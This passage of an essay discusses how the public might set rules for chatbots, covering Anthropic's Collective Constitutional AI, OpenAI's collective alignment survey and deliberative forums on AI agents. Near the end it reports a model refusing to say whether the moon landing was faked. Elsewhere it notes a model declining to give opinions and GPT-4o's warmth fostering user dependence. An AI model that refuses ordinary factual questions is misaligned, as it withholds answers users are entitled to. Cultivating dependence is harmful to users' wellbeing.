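Her objection has less force against a panel that sets rules for a chatbot, because the panel would take power from a company's staff instead of from voters. But it would apply fully if a developer cited its panel to resist a law, arguing that the people had already decided. It also applies to users who disagree with the panel and never heard its reasons. Publishing the briefing materials and the arguments on both sides would help those users judge the decision for themselves.

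### Public rules for a chatbot

Developers have tried several forms of public input. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to train a model on rules that members of the public had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot, so the sample left out some of the people who already had the least voice.

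Participants knew what their votes were for. Anthropic asked them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, Anthropic, 2023). They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules they considered unworkable, which left 275.

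Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, containing about 65% and 35% of them. Each statement received a score for consensus across the groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.45. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers' cutoff came to 0.723, so only the second statement would have become a rule.

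*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because the larger group can't impose a rule that the smaller one mostly rejects. But it protects only the groups the software finds. A statement that a tenth of each group rejects still scores 0.81 and passes, even if it affects those people most.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

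The public's model was also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. So a model that follows the public's rules won't necessarily reflect the public's opinions, and people may not want it to.

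The researchers kept much of the control. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, reworded the winning ones as instructions, and set the cutoff so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They asked nobody how to resolve conflicts between rules and left that to the model. The result didn't bind Anthropic, which later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The 2026 constitution is Anthropic's own document, and the company says publishing it lets people give useful feedback.

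### OpenAI's survey and later trials

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with its existing rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

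The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. Participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. That training may have led it to interpret vague rules in the way people would like.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. They adopted some and postponed others. The proposals they did not adopt included ones to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and to allow erotica. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single answers and hadn't considered wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a reasonable objection to treating quick rankings as final, but it is also a reason to let participants deliberate. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched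 what they had meant, though it acknowledged that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority. In 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment, which it called a public feedback mechanism.

Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, tried Fishkin's method in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people from the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. In *2025 Industry-Wide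 Forum on AI Agents*, Meta describes the forum as public consultation and makes no promise to follow the results. The Stanford lab, which Fishkin directs, planned another forum with more companies for 2026.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a trial from November 2026 in which AI agents deliberated about AI policy on behalf of individual people. This comes closer to the accountability Madison wanted, because each agent had a person to answer to. The 746 participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. On a scale where the single model's ratings are 0 and those for taking part in person are 100, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness.

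Agents could attend far more discussions than their owners have time for, and could consider information that a company can't make public. But agents had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who are good at instructing an AI could gain extra power without winning anyone's support. If the information is confidential, owners would also struggle to check whether their agent represented them well.

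In all these trials, the company could still ignore the result. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from capture by either, but it would have no way to enforce its decisions unless some government or company agreed to obey them.

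### The case for leaving developers in charge

Some decisions may rightly belong to the developer. Coyne argues that companies have property rights in their models, a reputation to protect and perhaps an interest in free speech. A newspaper can choose its house style, so an AI company can presumably decide whether its chatbot uses exclamation marks. Competition strengthens the argument, because users who dislike one company's choices can try another's.

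Responsibility is a further reason. A developer that writes the rules has to answer for them, while a panel's members leave when their work is done. Brown points out that nobody can hold them to account afterwards the way voters can with a politician. If a panel's rule led a chatbot to give dangerous advice, the developer could blame the panel, and the victims might find that nobody was responsible.

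These arguments have limits. Property rights are a weak basis for decisions that mostly affect other people, who can't protect themselves by switching to another chatbot. Property rights would also justify xAI's confidential instructions to its tutors. Coyne himself warns that leaving everything to designers risks elitism and paternalism. As for responsibility, the law could make a developer liable for its model no matter who chose the rules, although it might seem unfair to make a company pay for a rule it opposed.

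Voters choose lawmakers and can remove them, a power they don't have over any pool of raters. Lawmakers can also bind all developers at once. But legislation is too slow and too general to settle most of what raters judge, and a government that dictated chatbots' political answers could make the chatbots serve its own interests more thoroughly than any company could.

### A different role for each kind of question

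Coyne doesn't think any one role suits everything a chatbot does, so he recommends dividing the work by kind of question and collecting ratings separately for each.

Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne leaves the choice to the developer, with raters applying its judgment. Developers may want evidence of what customers like, but he sees no moral duty to consult anyone. He is right about exclamation marks, but less clearly right about the warmth that made some users depend on GPT-4o, because that dependence can affect their health.

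Whether it is offensive to repeat a crude word from a popular song depends on what a community thinks. Raters provide evidence of that community's standards, so the developer needs a representative sample and should record how their opinions differ. The developer also has to decide which community's standards to use, which is difficult for a chatbot that people use all over the world.

Whether a medical dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so raters supply evidence, and the developer should choose raters who know the subject. But many medical questions are only partly factual. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries could have settled some points with better evidence about what helps patients. Other points, such as how much risk to accept to keep someone talking, also involve values.

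Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but he thinks that deciding whether to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy, and that representatives of the public should make that choice. They might vote to withhold a true answer, but the opposite happened on a similar question in Anthropic's experiment. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the one with the company's rules refused to answer. This is only one example, but it gives some reason to think that ordinary people can be less timid than a developer.

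The answers to these questions can conflict, as when the most accurate reply is also offensive. Somebody then has to decide how much each quality counts, and Coyne notes that the same three roles are available for that decision. Developers now usually make the decision themselves when they weight different rewards. A deliberating panel might be well suited to it, because the panel would have to settle a few general priorities instead of judging millions of answers.
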